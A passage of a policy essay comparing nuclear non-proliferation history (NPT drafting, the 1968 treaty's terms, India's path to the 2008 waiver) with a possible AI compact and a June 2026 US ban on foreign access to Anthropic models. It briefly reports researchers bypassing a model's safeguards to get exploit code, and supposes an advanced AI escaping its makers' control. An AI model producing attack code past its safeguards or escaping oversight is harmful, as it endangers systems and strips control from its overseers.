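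Article VI, on disarmament, exists because the states without nuclear weapons asked for it. In April 1967 a State Department planner warned of their "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status", in a declassified memo published in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr 2018). In May, Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told Foster that the treaty should lead to disarmament and not merely freeze the weapons where they were. In mid-September Rusk was still resisting any legal guarantee of disarmament. A few days later Mexico's ambassador in Geneva, Jorge Castañeda, presented amendments that included a separate article on disarmament.

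To win votes, the two co-chairs adopted most of Mexico's proposals in weaker wording. A State Department telegram contains the Mexican text on peaceful technology, and Burr gives the Mexican text on disarmament.

| Subject | Mexico's proposal, September 1967 | Treaty, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing peaceful technology | states able to help "have the duty to contribute" | states able to help "shall also co-operate in contributing" |
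| Who must negotiate on disarmament | "Each nuclear-weapon State Party" | "Each of the Parties" |
| What the talks must cover | ending all tests and production, eliminating stockpiles and delivery systems | "effective measures" on the arms race and nuclear disarmament |
| Pace | "with all speed and perseverance" | "at an early date" for the arms race, no date for disarmament |

An intermediate draft, published by the National Security Archive, had even dropped the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". Sweden later got it back.

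Mexico also obtained an article protecting regional nuclear-free zones and another promising the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. That promise was never carried out, because the United States held that a peaceful nuclear explosive was the same as a bomb.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The date had already passed when the co-chairs submitted their draft, so no country could rush a test to qualify. Countries that tested later could join only by giving up their weapons. This was one reason India, which tested in 1974, stayed out. Changing the definition would require a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

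Article X allows a party to leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The party has to describe those events but needs nobody's permission. US officials warned near the end of the negotiations that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" while in the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build a bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). The NPT therefore leaves room for hedging. MIRI's draft AI agreement would try to remove that room by making a departing state surrender its large chip clusters first.

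The same article required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty and for how long. In 1966 Fisher had proposed a much shorter term, five or ten years, so that West Germany would not feel it was giving up the bomb forever. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, though Timerbaev notes that they did so only after the nuclear powers had repeated their promise to disarm. The need to agree on an extension had given the states without nuclear weapons some leverage, which they lost once the treaty was extended indefinitely.

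These terms explain the main grievance against the treaty. A government without nuclear weapons can break its side of the bargain on a known date, by refusing an inspector or moving some uranium, but it is hard to prove that a nuclear-armed government has broken its promise to negotiate in good faith. Italy complained in 1968 of the same "second-class status" that American planners had feared, and Burr reports that disappointment over disarmament later fed support for a treaty banning the weapons outright, which the UN adopted in 2017. Washington and Moscow have cut their arsenals by about 85% from Cold War levels, but they made most of those cuts after the Cold War ended, more than twenty years after the treaty was signed.

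### Collusion, or a common interest?

Scholars used to explain the NPT either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else or as a grand bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that neither the cartel nor the bargain would have worked without the other.

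The argument is that the superpowers could force only a few determined states to give up the bomb, because doing so took threats, sanctions and strained relations. Most states had to comply willingly, and they were prepared to because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. But a handful wanted the bomb whatever the others did, and if those states got it, their neighbours would reconsider. The superpowers therefore had to work together to stop the handful, because if only one enforced the rules, the other could quietly let its own clients get the bomb.

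Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes hid it, and acted at the expense of particular states. The two could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. On this account, they changed their minds after France and China got nuclear weapons and became much harder to manage as allies. Coe and Vaynman also collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules, and concluded that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced proliferation.

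The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the account of motives in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). He argues that Moscow's main concern was always Germany, and that the bigger change was the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which forced both sides to stabilise Europe. Non-proliferation was partly a result of that. He adds that both powers relaxed the rules when they had more urgent priorities. For example, Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974, when West Germany had already signed the treaty and a nuclear India might help balance China.

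On the Soviet side, the negotiating record favours Nuti. Timerbaev's account of the talks mentions West Germany constantly, and China mainly as a source of embarrassing propaganda. But the disagreement is about why the superpowers began to collude. Nuti accepts that they did collude once they had agreed on Article I.

A more charitable explanation for the treaty's success is that countries without nuclear weapons acted in their own interest. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) describes how each new member made the others more confident that their neighbours were not building a bomb, which made their own restraint safer. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that most countries weighed the pros and cons of the bomb and decided against it. George Bunn, one of the treaty's American drafters, estimated in *The World's Non-Proliferation Regime in Time* that 30 to 40 nations would have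 nuclear weapons without the NPT. He is not a neutral judge, and his estimate cannot be tested. American security guarantees, which Scheinman lists among the causes, probably also contributed.

This explanation is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's, since their model needs most states to join willingly. It raises a problem for an AI agreement, because states have less to gain from their neighbours' restraint. Argentina had an obvious reason to want a Brazil without the bomb, but South Korea gains much less from a Japan without frontier models, and its companies would like to use Japanese ones. Neighbours' restraint would be worth as much as it was in the nuclear case only if governments came to believe that an advanced AI system built anywhere could escape its makers' control and harm everyone. Otherwise, most states will be less willing to join, and the two powers will have too many states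 to coerce.

### France and China stay out

France had a seat on the Geneva committee but took no part in its work, while China, which had no seat, treated the treaty as a superpower plot. Both had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty's cut-off date, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so they could join at any time with the privileges of nuclear-weapon states, but neither did so until 1992.

The absence of France and China did limited damage. The treaty needed ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states, and it took effect in March 1970. France announced in 1968 that it would behave as if it had joined. But for 22 years the ban on helping others to build a bomb did not legally bind either country, though both knew how to build one. Their absence also gave the United States an excuse when Miki pressed for a stronger promise on disarmament. Rusk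 replied that it was difficult to move forward without France and China.

The treaty's membership grew from more than 160 parties (Bunn 1994) to 185 in April 1998 (Acronym Institute 1998). The present total of 191 includes North Korea, whose withdrawal is in dispute.

France and China eventually joined the treaty, but they gave up very little by doing so, because they kept their weapons and their status as nuclear powers. Their joining is therefore weak evidence that outsiders in general come round. The comparable case in AI would be a middle power that already had a frontier model when Washington and Beijing set the cutoff, and that country could stay outside for decades and lose little. Any country that suspected a cutoff was coming would have good reason to build a frontier model first. Washington and Beijing could prevent this by choosing a cutoff date in the past, as the United States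 and the Soviet Union did, though they would certainly make some enemies.

### The case for the nuclear analogy

People often cite this precedent. In 2026, Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for "an AI equivalent to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty", as the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

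The political resemblance is close. In both cases two rivals are far ahead of everyone else and have a reason to stay there, and any general rules they write will fall more heavily on others. The physical inputs are also similar. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares advanced chips to enriched uranium because each is a finite input that few actors can produce or obtain in quantity, and the final product is impossible without it. Hatz cites an analysis by Baker, which concludes that inspectors could make verifying an AI agreement roughly as manageable as verifying nuclear weapons agreements has been, if they concentrate on hardware and somebody develops the methods in time.

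Hatz defends the analogy more modestly, arguing that a precedent can be useful even when it does not fit, because the failures are instructive. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux, another scholar in the review, argues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and found a shared interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to other states. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+" that would limit the spread of advanced AI, set rules for its use and create a mechanism for sharing its benefits.

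### The case against it

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think that comparing AI to nuclear technology misleads policymakers. Nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear fission is still in weapons, whereas AI is useful almost everywhere and most of its uses are commercial. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but chips do so only for a while, because people smuggle them, Chinese firms are learning to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number that a developer needs.

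Horowitz and Kahn also point out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old weapon changes how others treat it. AI's value rises gradually with performance, so a model somewhat behind the frontier is still useful. They say superintelligence might be an exception, although in June 2025 they considered the concept unproven. A sharp threshold in AI has been easier to imagine since Mythos alarmed Washington and Beijing.

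An agreement between the United States and China would weaken one of these objections. Horowitz and Kahn expect the chip cartel to fail largely because China will become an alternative supplier. If China joined the cartel, its progress in making chips would strengthen the controls. A middle power that neither country would supply would have to build the whole supply chain itself, which is harder than enriching uranium and would take many years.

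Their other objections still hold. Anyone can copy an open-weight model for free once its developer releases it, whereas a customer who buys a reactor cannot copy it for free. The controls could therefore work only on the next generation of models.

AI's everyday economic uses would make a bargain like the NPT harder to strike. The NPT could offer states without nuclear weapons electricity in exchange for giving up bombs, because inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material and account for both. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that AI has no such line between civil and military programmes. The same model can write software for a bank and attack its network. A government that signed away frontier AI would be giving up part of the benefit it hoped to receive in return, so it would want much more than the access to peaceful technology that Article IV promises.

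The negotiators of the 1960s also had an advantage because their governments owned the weapons they were bargaining over, whereas private companies build frontier AI models. Governments can give companies orders, but companies also lobby, hire each other's engineers and move abroad. A middle power would have to police its own firms while they complained about lost business.

The "haves" would also be harder to define in AI than in nuclear weapons. Article IX relies on an explosion, which is hard to hide and happens on a particular date. A threshold set in FLOP would lose its meaning as algorithms improved, and a list of "frontier states" might be out of date within a year. It is not obvious, for example, whether South Korea would qualify. If the United States and China could move the threshold, every other country would have a permanent reason to argue about it.

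The most serious difference may be the relationship between the two powers. Washington and Moscow began to cooperate when each had stopped seeing an advantage in arming its friends and, if Nuti is right, when they were approaching parity. The United States is still far ahead of China in computing power, and both are offering AI to other countries to win them over, much as the superpowers of the 1950s shared nuclear technology with selected clients. A middle power with something to sell or a vote to trade will do better while this competition lasts, and it has little reason to hope for an AI equivalent of the 1968 treaty.

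## June 2026: the United States cuts off foreign access to the strongest models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The ban lasted 18 days and is the closest thing so far to a real test of how countries react to losing access to frontier AI. Unlike under a US–China agreement, the United States acted alone, against one American company, and Chinese models stayed available.

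### From 50 partners to a worldwide ban

Some weeks earlier, the US government had started deciding who could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April but gave it only to about 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, the White House soon blocked a plan to raise the number to 120, citing national security and limited computing power. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, publicly called for European access. In May, the Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How warned parliament not to assume that the government would always get new frontier models early.

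The main events of the next few weeks were these:

- 2 June: Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The same day, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show new models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners".
- 9 June: Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, went to the public. Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.
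- 12 June: Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to stop all access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.
- 26 June: Lutnick let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI, at the government's request, launched its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public.
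- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was back only for American organisations, while Anthropic discussed foreign partners with the government, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.
- 9 July: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public.

The limits on GPT-5.6 kept out most Americans as well as most foreigners. The people involved disagreed about what the limits were, which left foreign ministries with little information about the American rule. Quartz (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 had 20 initial partners and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". When the limits ended, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July.

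### The letter and the reason for it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes. It had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

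The letter's legal grounds were a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave the risk of such diversion as the reason for the order, according to a Reuters report on the letter carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the ban covered all foreigners, so Anthropic needed a licence even to serve a Canadian bank. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on military-intelligence grounds.

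It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A customer abroad sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model. The Commerce Department said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that a foreign laboratory could collect enough answers to train a copycat model (distillation). The essay finds this weak because the same regulations exempt ordinary compiled software, which a determined engineer can also reverse-engineer. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

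The order's weak legal basis did not help the countries that lost access. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening because Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Other parts of the US government did not get a chance to object either. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

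The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including its own smallest model and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites press reports that some of the officials involved also came to see the Amazon report as misleading. A foreign government could therefore lose access because US officials misjudged a danger, and have no way to correct the mistake.

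### Reactions at Évian and in allied capitals

The order came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian in France. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" and fail to diversify (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*).

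At the summit, the Europeans mostly asked the United States to restore their access. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the leaders and technology executives that sharing the best models was in the "mutual interest" of both sides, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington (The National (2026) quotes both). President Emmanuel Macron of France was more critical, saying it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models but calling their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to the Associated Press in Newsday (2026). Downing Street privately asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026).

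The G7 leaders adopted nine unanimous statements at Évian on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling, none of them about frontier models. Macron could announce only a plan, in the closing press conference published as Macron (2026), in *G7*, for a platform for democracies to set common standards and share information about security risks. Ministers were to work on it in September.

Outside government, some European lawmakers went further and called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance sent European customers looking for alternatives. Kerry argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that the new order would do similar damage because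 it treated allies as adversaries. IAPP's commentary instead describes the episode as a security problem that needs clearer rules, not as a weapon against Europe.

IAPP has the better account of the motive. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in practice the order cut off Americans too. Allies mostly seem not to have been the target. But Kerry's prediction doesn't depend on the motive, because a hospital or central bank that loses a tool overnight has the same reason to look for another supplier whether or not anyone meant to hurt it.

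### What Washington asked for in return

During the summit, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The National reported that these partners could be countries or companies. American statements in the following weeks did not specify what an ally would have to offer to qualify.

To get the ban lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments. Sobhan's account of the letter mentions no conditions for foreign governments.

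Trump's remarks were more about rivalry than trust. "We are leading everybody by a lot," he said in an interview quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, and he warned that Europe was losing its way in business. On the day the ban ended, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. In August the White House showed companies a framework, which it did not plan to publish, for reviewing new models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

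This left allies in a worse position than the NPT had left countries without nuclear weapons. A government that wanted reactor fuel in 1970 knew which inspections it had to accept, even if suppliers later became stricter. In the summer of 2026 an ally could only try to be useful to Washington and hope for access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that partners be included in the process so that the controls would not be "something that gets imposed". CEPA warned that Washington could withdraw even trusted status at will.

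### Money, suppliers and assurances

The cut-off led to more announced plans than actual purchases. Macron said that France would increase funding for its own AI industry as insurance against a breakdown in cooperation. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, a group of companies in Britain including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission had presented a package on technological sovereignty earlier in June, so the cut-off cannot have caused it, though it probably made the package easier to defend. The roughly 135 state-funded AI projects that Kerry counts in 46 countries are also mostly evidence of a trend that began before the cut-off.

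None of this could replace an American frontier model soon. When the summit opened, Semafor pointed out that Mistral, France's leading AI company, was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's.

There is less evidence of governments changing suppliers. RUSI's essay predicts that more countries will turn to open-weight models, but some of its examples started before the ban, such as Latam-GPT, which Chile's president announced in February. The Commission still seemed to want American models. On 1 July its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos and that in the meantime it had another American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

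The EU also sent a delegation to the United States to arrange a dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, though Regnier added that European laws were "not up for negotiation". In the week before the ban ended, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, as Axios noted. Officials had presumably been preparing to sign for months, so the ban did not prompt them to join. But they went ahead despite the ban, when a government that wanted to protest could have postponed the ceremony without consequence.

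The allies therefore sought a bargain for access, with some hedging in case they failed to get one. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere described governments' approach as joining Pax Silica, working with American suppliers where possible and building "around what we can't". Whether their pleas helped is less clear. Lutnick justified both the partial and the full reopening by what Anthropic had done, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Anthropic got the terms because it had something to concede, though allied pressure may have helped behind the scenes.

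Eighteen days is also too short to show what governments would do under a lasting ban. Building a data centre or rewriting procurement rules takes much longer, and most officials could reasonably expect the order to be temporary.

### Did open-weight models soften the blow?

The ban left Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale everywhere, so a foreign company could go back to the model it had used the week before and had little need for a non-American substitute for ordinary work. The ban was therefore a poor test of whether a country could rely on open-weight models alone.

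Other evidence suggests that it could for most office and programming tasks. ORF Middle East judged in May that Chinese open-weight models were already good enough for most business uses. DeepSeek's V4 cost about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7, then one of Anthropic's leading models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models handled over 45% of weekly traffic in April, up from under 2% in October 2024. OpenRouter's customers are sensitive to price and not typical of governments, but no ban forced them to switch.

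Cyber-defence is harder to replace, and it was the main reason central banks and security agencies wanted Mythos. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, estimated in the spring that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match the Mythos of April 2026 in about December. In June, Anthropic similarly expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to twelve months. As of early December, the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best American ones. RUSI's essay reports that some had come close on hacking tests, but that closed models were still better at the hardest part, working out how to exploit a flaw.

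An eight-month delay matters little to a company that drafts contracts, but much more to a bank whose attackers may have the newer model. CEPA mentions reports that China had gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions, which would increase that risk.

Open-weight models also create dependencies. Developers usually keep the training data secret, so users cannot rule out hidden weaknesses. Running a large model also still takes chips that Washington controls. ORF Middle East expected countries that widely adopted Chinese models to face American scrutiny, much as buyers of Huawei's telephone equipment had.

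How useful the substitute will be depends on the gap between the best systems and the cheap or open alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the "frontier premium." If the gap stays small, a ban like the one in June is a nuisance. If progress is fast and the gap grows, Washington has both more reason to restrict its best models and more power over the countries that need them.

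In June, the alternatives to American models included Chinese ones because Beijing had no reason to hold them back. If the United States and China agreed to stop open releases but kept improving their own models, other countries would fall further behind with each new generation.

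## India: refusal, sanctions and a negotiated exception

India never signed the NPT. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, spent the next 34 years largely shut out of the world's nuclear trade, and in 2008 won an exception that no other country outside the treaty has received. This history offers only limited support for refusing an AI compact and waiting for better terms, because India built its bomb mostly with its own uranium and engineers, whereas its AI runs on American chips.

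### Balanced obligations, 1965–68

India was one of the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee, so it took part in negotiating the treaty. In May 1965 its UN ambassador, B. N. Chakravarty, offered to renounce the bomb on certain conditions. The nuclear powers would have to stop spreading their weapons, promise not to use them on countries that had none, and start disarming, beginning with a test ban and a freeze on production. The UN would also have to protect any country that a nuclear power threatened. That November the General Assembly adopted part of this idea and resolved that a treaty should contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations".

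The 1967 US–Soviet draft met few of these conditions. India's delegate in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, said that non-nuclear countries could tolerate apartheid in nuclear weapons but not in the peaceful use of the atom.

India also had a security problem that the treaty did not solve. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964. Jaswant Singh writes in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) that two Indian prime ministers sought international guarantees and found none. The superpowers would offer only a Security Council resolution, in June 1968, promising help to treaty members under nuclear attack or threat, and any permanent member could veto that help. India abstained on both the resolution and the General Assembly vote approving the treaty, and it did not sign the treaty.

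India was in a weak position to refuse. During the droughts of 1965 to 1967 it depended on American wheat, which President Johnson released in small instalments to keep pressure on the Indian government. The United States and China could easily overestimate how far economic dependence will push a government to sign an agreement when it thinks its security is at stake.

### The 1974 test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

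On 18 May 1974 India set off a device under the desert at Pokhran and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had broken no treaty, but Canada felt cheated and ended nuclear cooperation with India.

The following year, seven exporting countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London to stop this from happening again. They formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has no treaty. Its members agree by consensus on a list of exports that need inspections or special restraint, and each applies the list through its own laws. France could take part although it was still outside the NPT. In 1992 the group adopted a much stricter rule, under which members would refuse nuclear exports to any country, apart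 from the five recognised nuclear powers, that did not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. India would not accept them because some of its facilities made material for weapons.

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for 30 years to two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. In 1978 Congress passed a law that required full inspections, which led the United States to stop shipments in the early 1980s despite the agreement. The reactors kept running because India could buy fuel from other countries, first France and later China and Russia.

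The denials spread to other technologies, including computers. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India one of its best Cray supercomputers and offered a weaker machine for weather forecasting. The Indian government set up its own computing centre, which finished a supercomputer called PARAM 8000 in 1991. Indians often cite this as proof that denial breeds self-reliance. The story partly supports that claim, since India managed without the American computer, but it still depended on foreign chips because PARAM's designers got their speed by linking many small processors from Inmos, a British company.

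### Jaswant Singh's case for the 1998 tests

India tested five more devices on 11 and 13 May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan carried out its own tests at the end of the month. On 6 June the UN Security Council unanimously condemned both countries in Resolution 1172, which called on them to stop their weapons programmes and join the NPT without conditions. It imposed no sanctions but encouraged governments to withhold technology that could help either programme. The United States cut off aid and credits under its own law, and Japan froze new aid.

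Singh, then a senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, responded in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* that autumn. The essay argues India's case, but it explains better than any other text why India stopped living with unequal rules after thirty years.

According to Singh, India could have kept an untested nuclear option indefinitely if the nuclear powers' privileges had stayed provisional, but two events in the 1990s ended that. In 1995 the parties made the NPT permanent, which in Singh's view made five countries' arsenals legitimate forever. The next year negotiators finished a treaty banning nuclear tests that could take effect only after 44 named countries had joined, including India, which had already said it would not. Singh calls this condition coercive and says it breaks the rule that a treaty cannot bind a country that has not accepted it.

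Singh's second complaint is that the rules were not enforced. China helped Pakistan's nuclear programme while the United States, he says, was unwilling or unable to stop it, so India was worse off for obeying rules that others broke without penalty. He adds that by 1998 nuclear weapons protected most of the world. The United States protected its allies in Europe and Asia, and Russia and China had their own arsenals. Only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. Singh calls this division "nuclear apartheid" and concludes that India would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for all.

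The end of the essay is more conciliatory than its title. Singh offers a moratorium on further tests, talks on ending the production of bomb material, and an agreement not to use nuclear weapons first. He also writes that India's new nuclear status is not one "for others to grant." India would therefore observe much of what the rules required while rejecting the inferior status that went with them.

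Critics in the region did not believe the security argument. Himal, a South Asian magazine, published a reply arguing that India had been safer in May 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved, and that India had always called nuclear deterrence abhorrent. Others attributed the timing to the Bharatiya Janata Party, which had just come to power and had long wanted the bomb. Singh answers that a party looking for votes would have needed only one simple explosion, whereas the tests covered a range of designs. That is a fair point about the number of devices, but it does not explain why the government tested within two months of taking office.

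Party politics also explains only part of India's decision to test. According to the Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence*, Indian leaders had reached a new consensus, the public was eager for recognition, and a different government might well have tested sooner or later. If so, the permanent extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 mattered a good deal, because it removed the main reason to wait. An AI compact with no end date could have the same effect on governments that would have tolerated a temporary one.

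### From sanctions to the 2008 exception

Singh and the American deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, met fourteen times between 1998 and 2000. Talbott's memoir, whose first chapter is online at Brookings (2016), explains that the two men called their talks an engagement as well as a dialogue because a dialogue need not change anyone's mind. The talks changed few minds, and India never signed the test ban. The United States lifted most of its remaining sanctions in September 2001, when it wanted help in Afghanistan.

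In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a much larger bargain. The United States would open civil nuclear trade with India, and India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open only the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors.

| Open to inspectors | Closed to inspectors |
|---|---|
| 14 of 22 power reactors built or under construction, in stages up to 2014 | the other 8 power reactors |
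| imported reactors and fuel | reactors that make plutonium for weapons |
| future reactors that India decides to call civilian | future reactors that India does not call civilian, and the fast breeder programme |

Only eight of the 14 reactors that India agreed to open to inspection were a new concession. Foreign countries had supplied the other six, which were already under inspection or due to be. India also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and to follow the nuclear suppliers' export rules. It did not promise to stop making material for bombs, and American critics complained that imported fuel would free its own scarce uranium for weapons.

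The bargain then had to pass through several institutions. Congress changed American law in December 2006. In India, the communist parties withdrew their parliamentary support for the government over what they saw as submission to Washington, and Manmohan Singh survived a confidence vote in July 2008 by 19 votes. The IAEA's board approved the inspection agreement on 1 August.

The hardest step was getting a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because any of its 45 members could block it. Russia and France wanted to sell reactors and supported the waiver. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others wanted trade to end automatically if India tested again, and a first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement. Before the second, the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly reaffirmed India's moratorium on nuclear tests, while American officials lobbied the remaining opponents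 one by one. China raised late objections but did not block the decision, and the group adopted the waiver on 6 September. It contains no automatic cut-off, although members can meet to decide what to do if India tests.

Because of its experience with Tarapur, India insisted on written assurances about fuel. Washington agreed to support an Indian stockpile and, if supplies failed, to bring in other sellers such as Russia, France and Britain.

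### Did refusal pay?

On one reading, India showed that a large country can refuse an unequal treaty and still eventually get the benefits. It kept its weapons, gained access to foreign uranium and never accepted the status it had objected to in 1968. Canada, which had stopped nuclear supplies to India after the first test, was selling it uranium again by 2015.

The other reading focuses on the 34 years before the waiver. India had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 but had less than half that in 2008. Its reactors were running at about half capacity for lack of uranium, and nuclear power supplied roughly 3% of the country's electricity. Even fifteen years after the waiver, no American company had begun building a reactor in India, partly because of India's accident liability law. In 2016, China blocked India's application to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

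Both readings are accurate, and choosing between them depends mostly on how much one thinks the bomb was worth to India. For a forecast, it is more useful to ask why the exception came in 2008 and not in 1985. India's nuclear programme had not become much more acceptable, but its economy was growing fast and Washington wanted a partner to balance China. Refusing the treaty let India keep its weapons, but it won the exception because of its size and its usefulness against China. Pakistan also refused the treaty, tested in the same month and asked for the same deal, but did not get it.

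### The AI bargain with Washington

The United States also briefly put India in a lower class for AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced chips, with India in the second. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, writes that relations were still bad that year because of tariffs and Trump's involvement in the India–Pakistan conflict of May.

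They recovered in February 2026, when New Delhi hosted the fourth of the global AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first in the Global South. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that it ended with a joint declaration and a headline figure of $200 billion in investment. On the last day, 20 February, India signed the Pax Silica declaration. It had not been among the first signatories in December, and the American ambassador had announced its invitation only in January.

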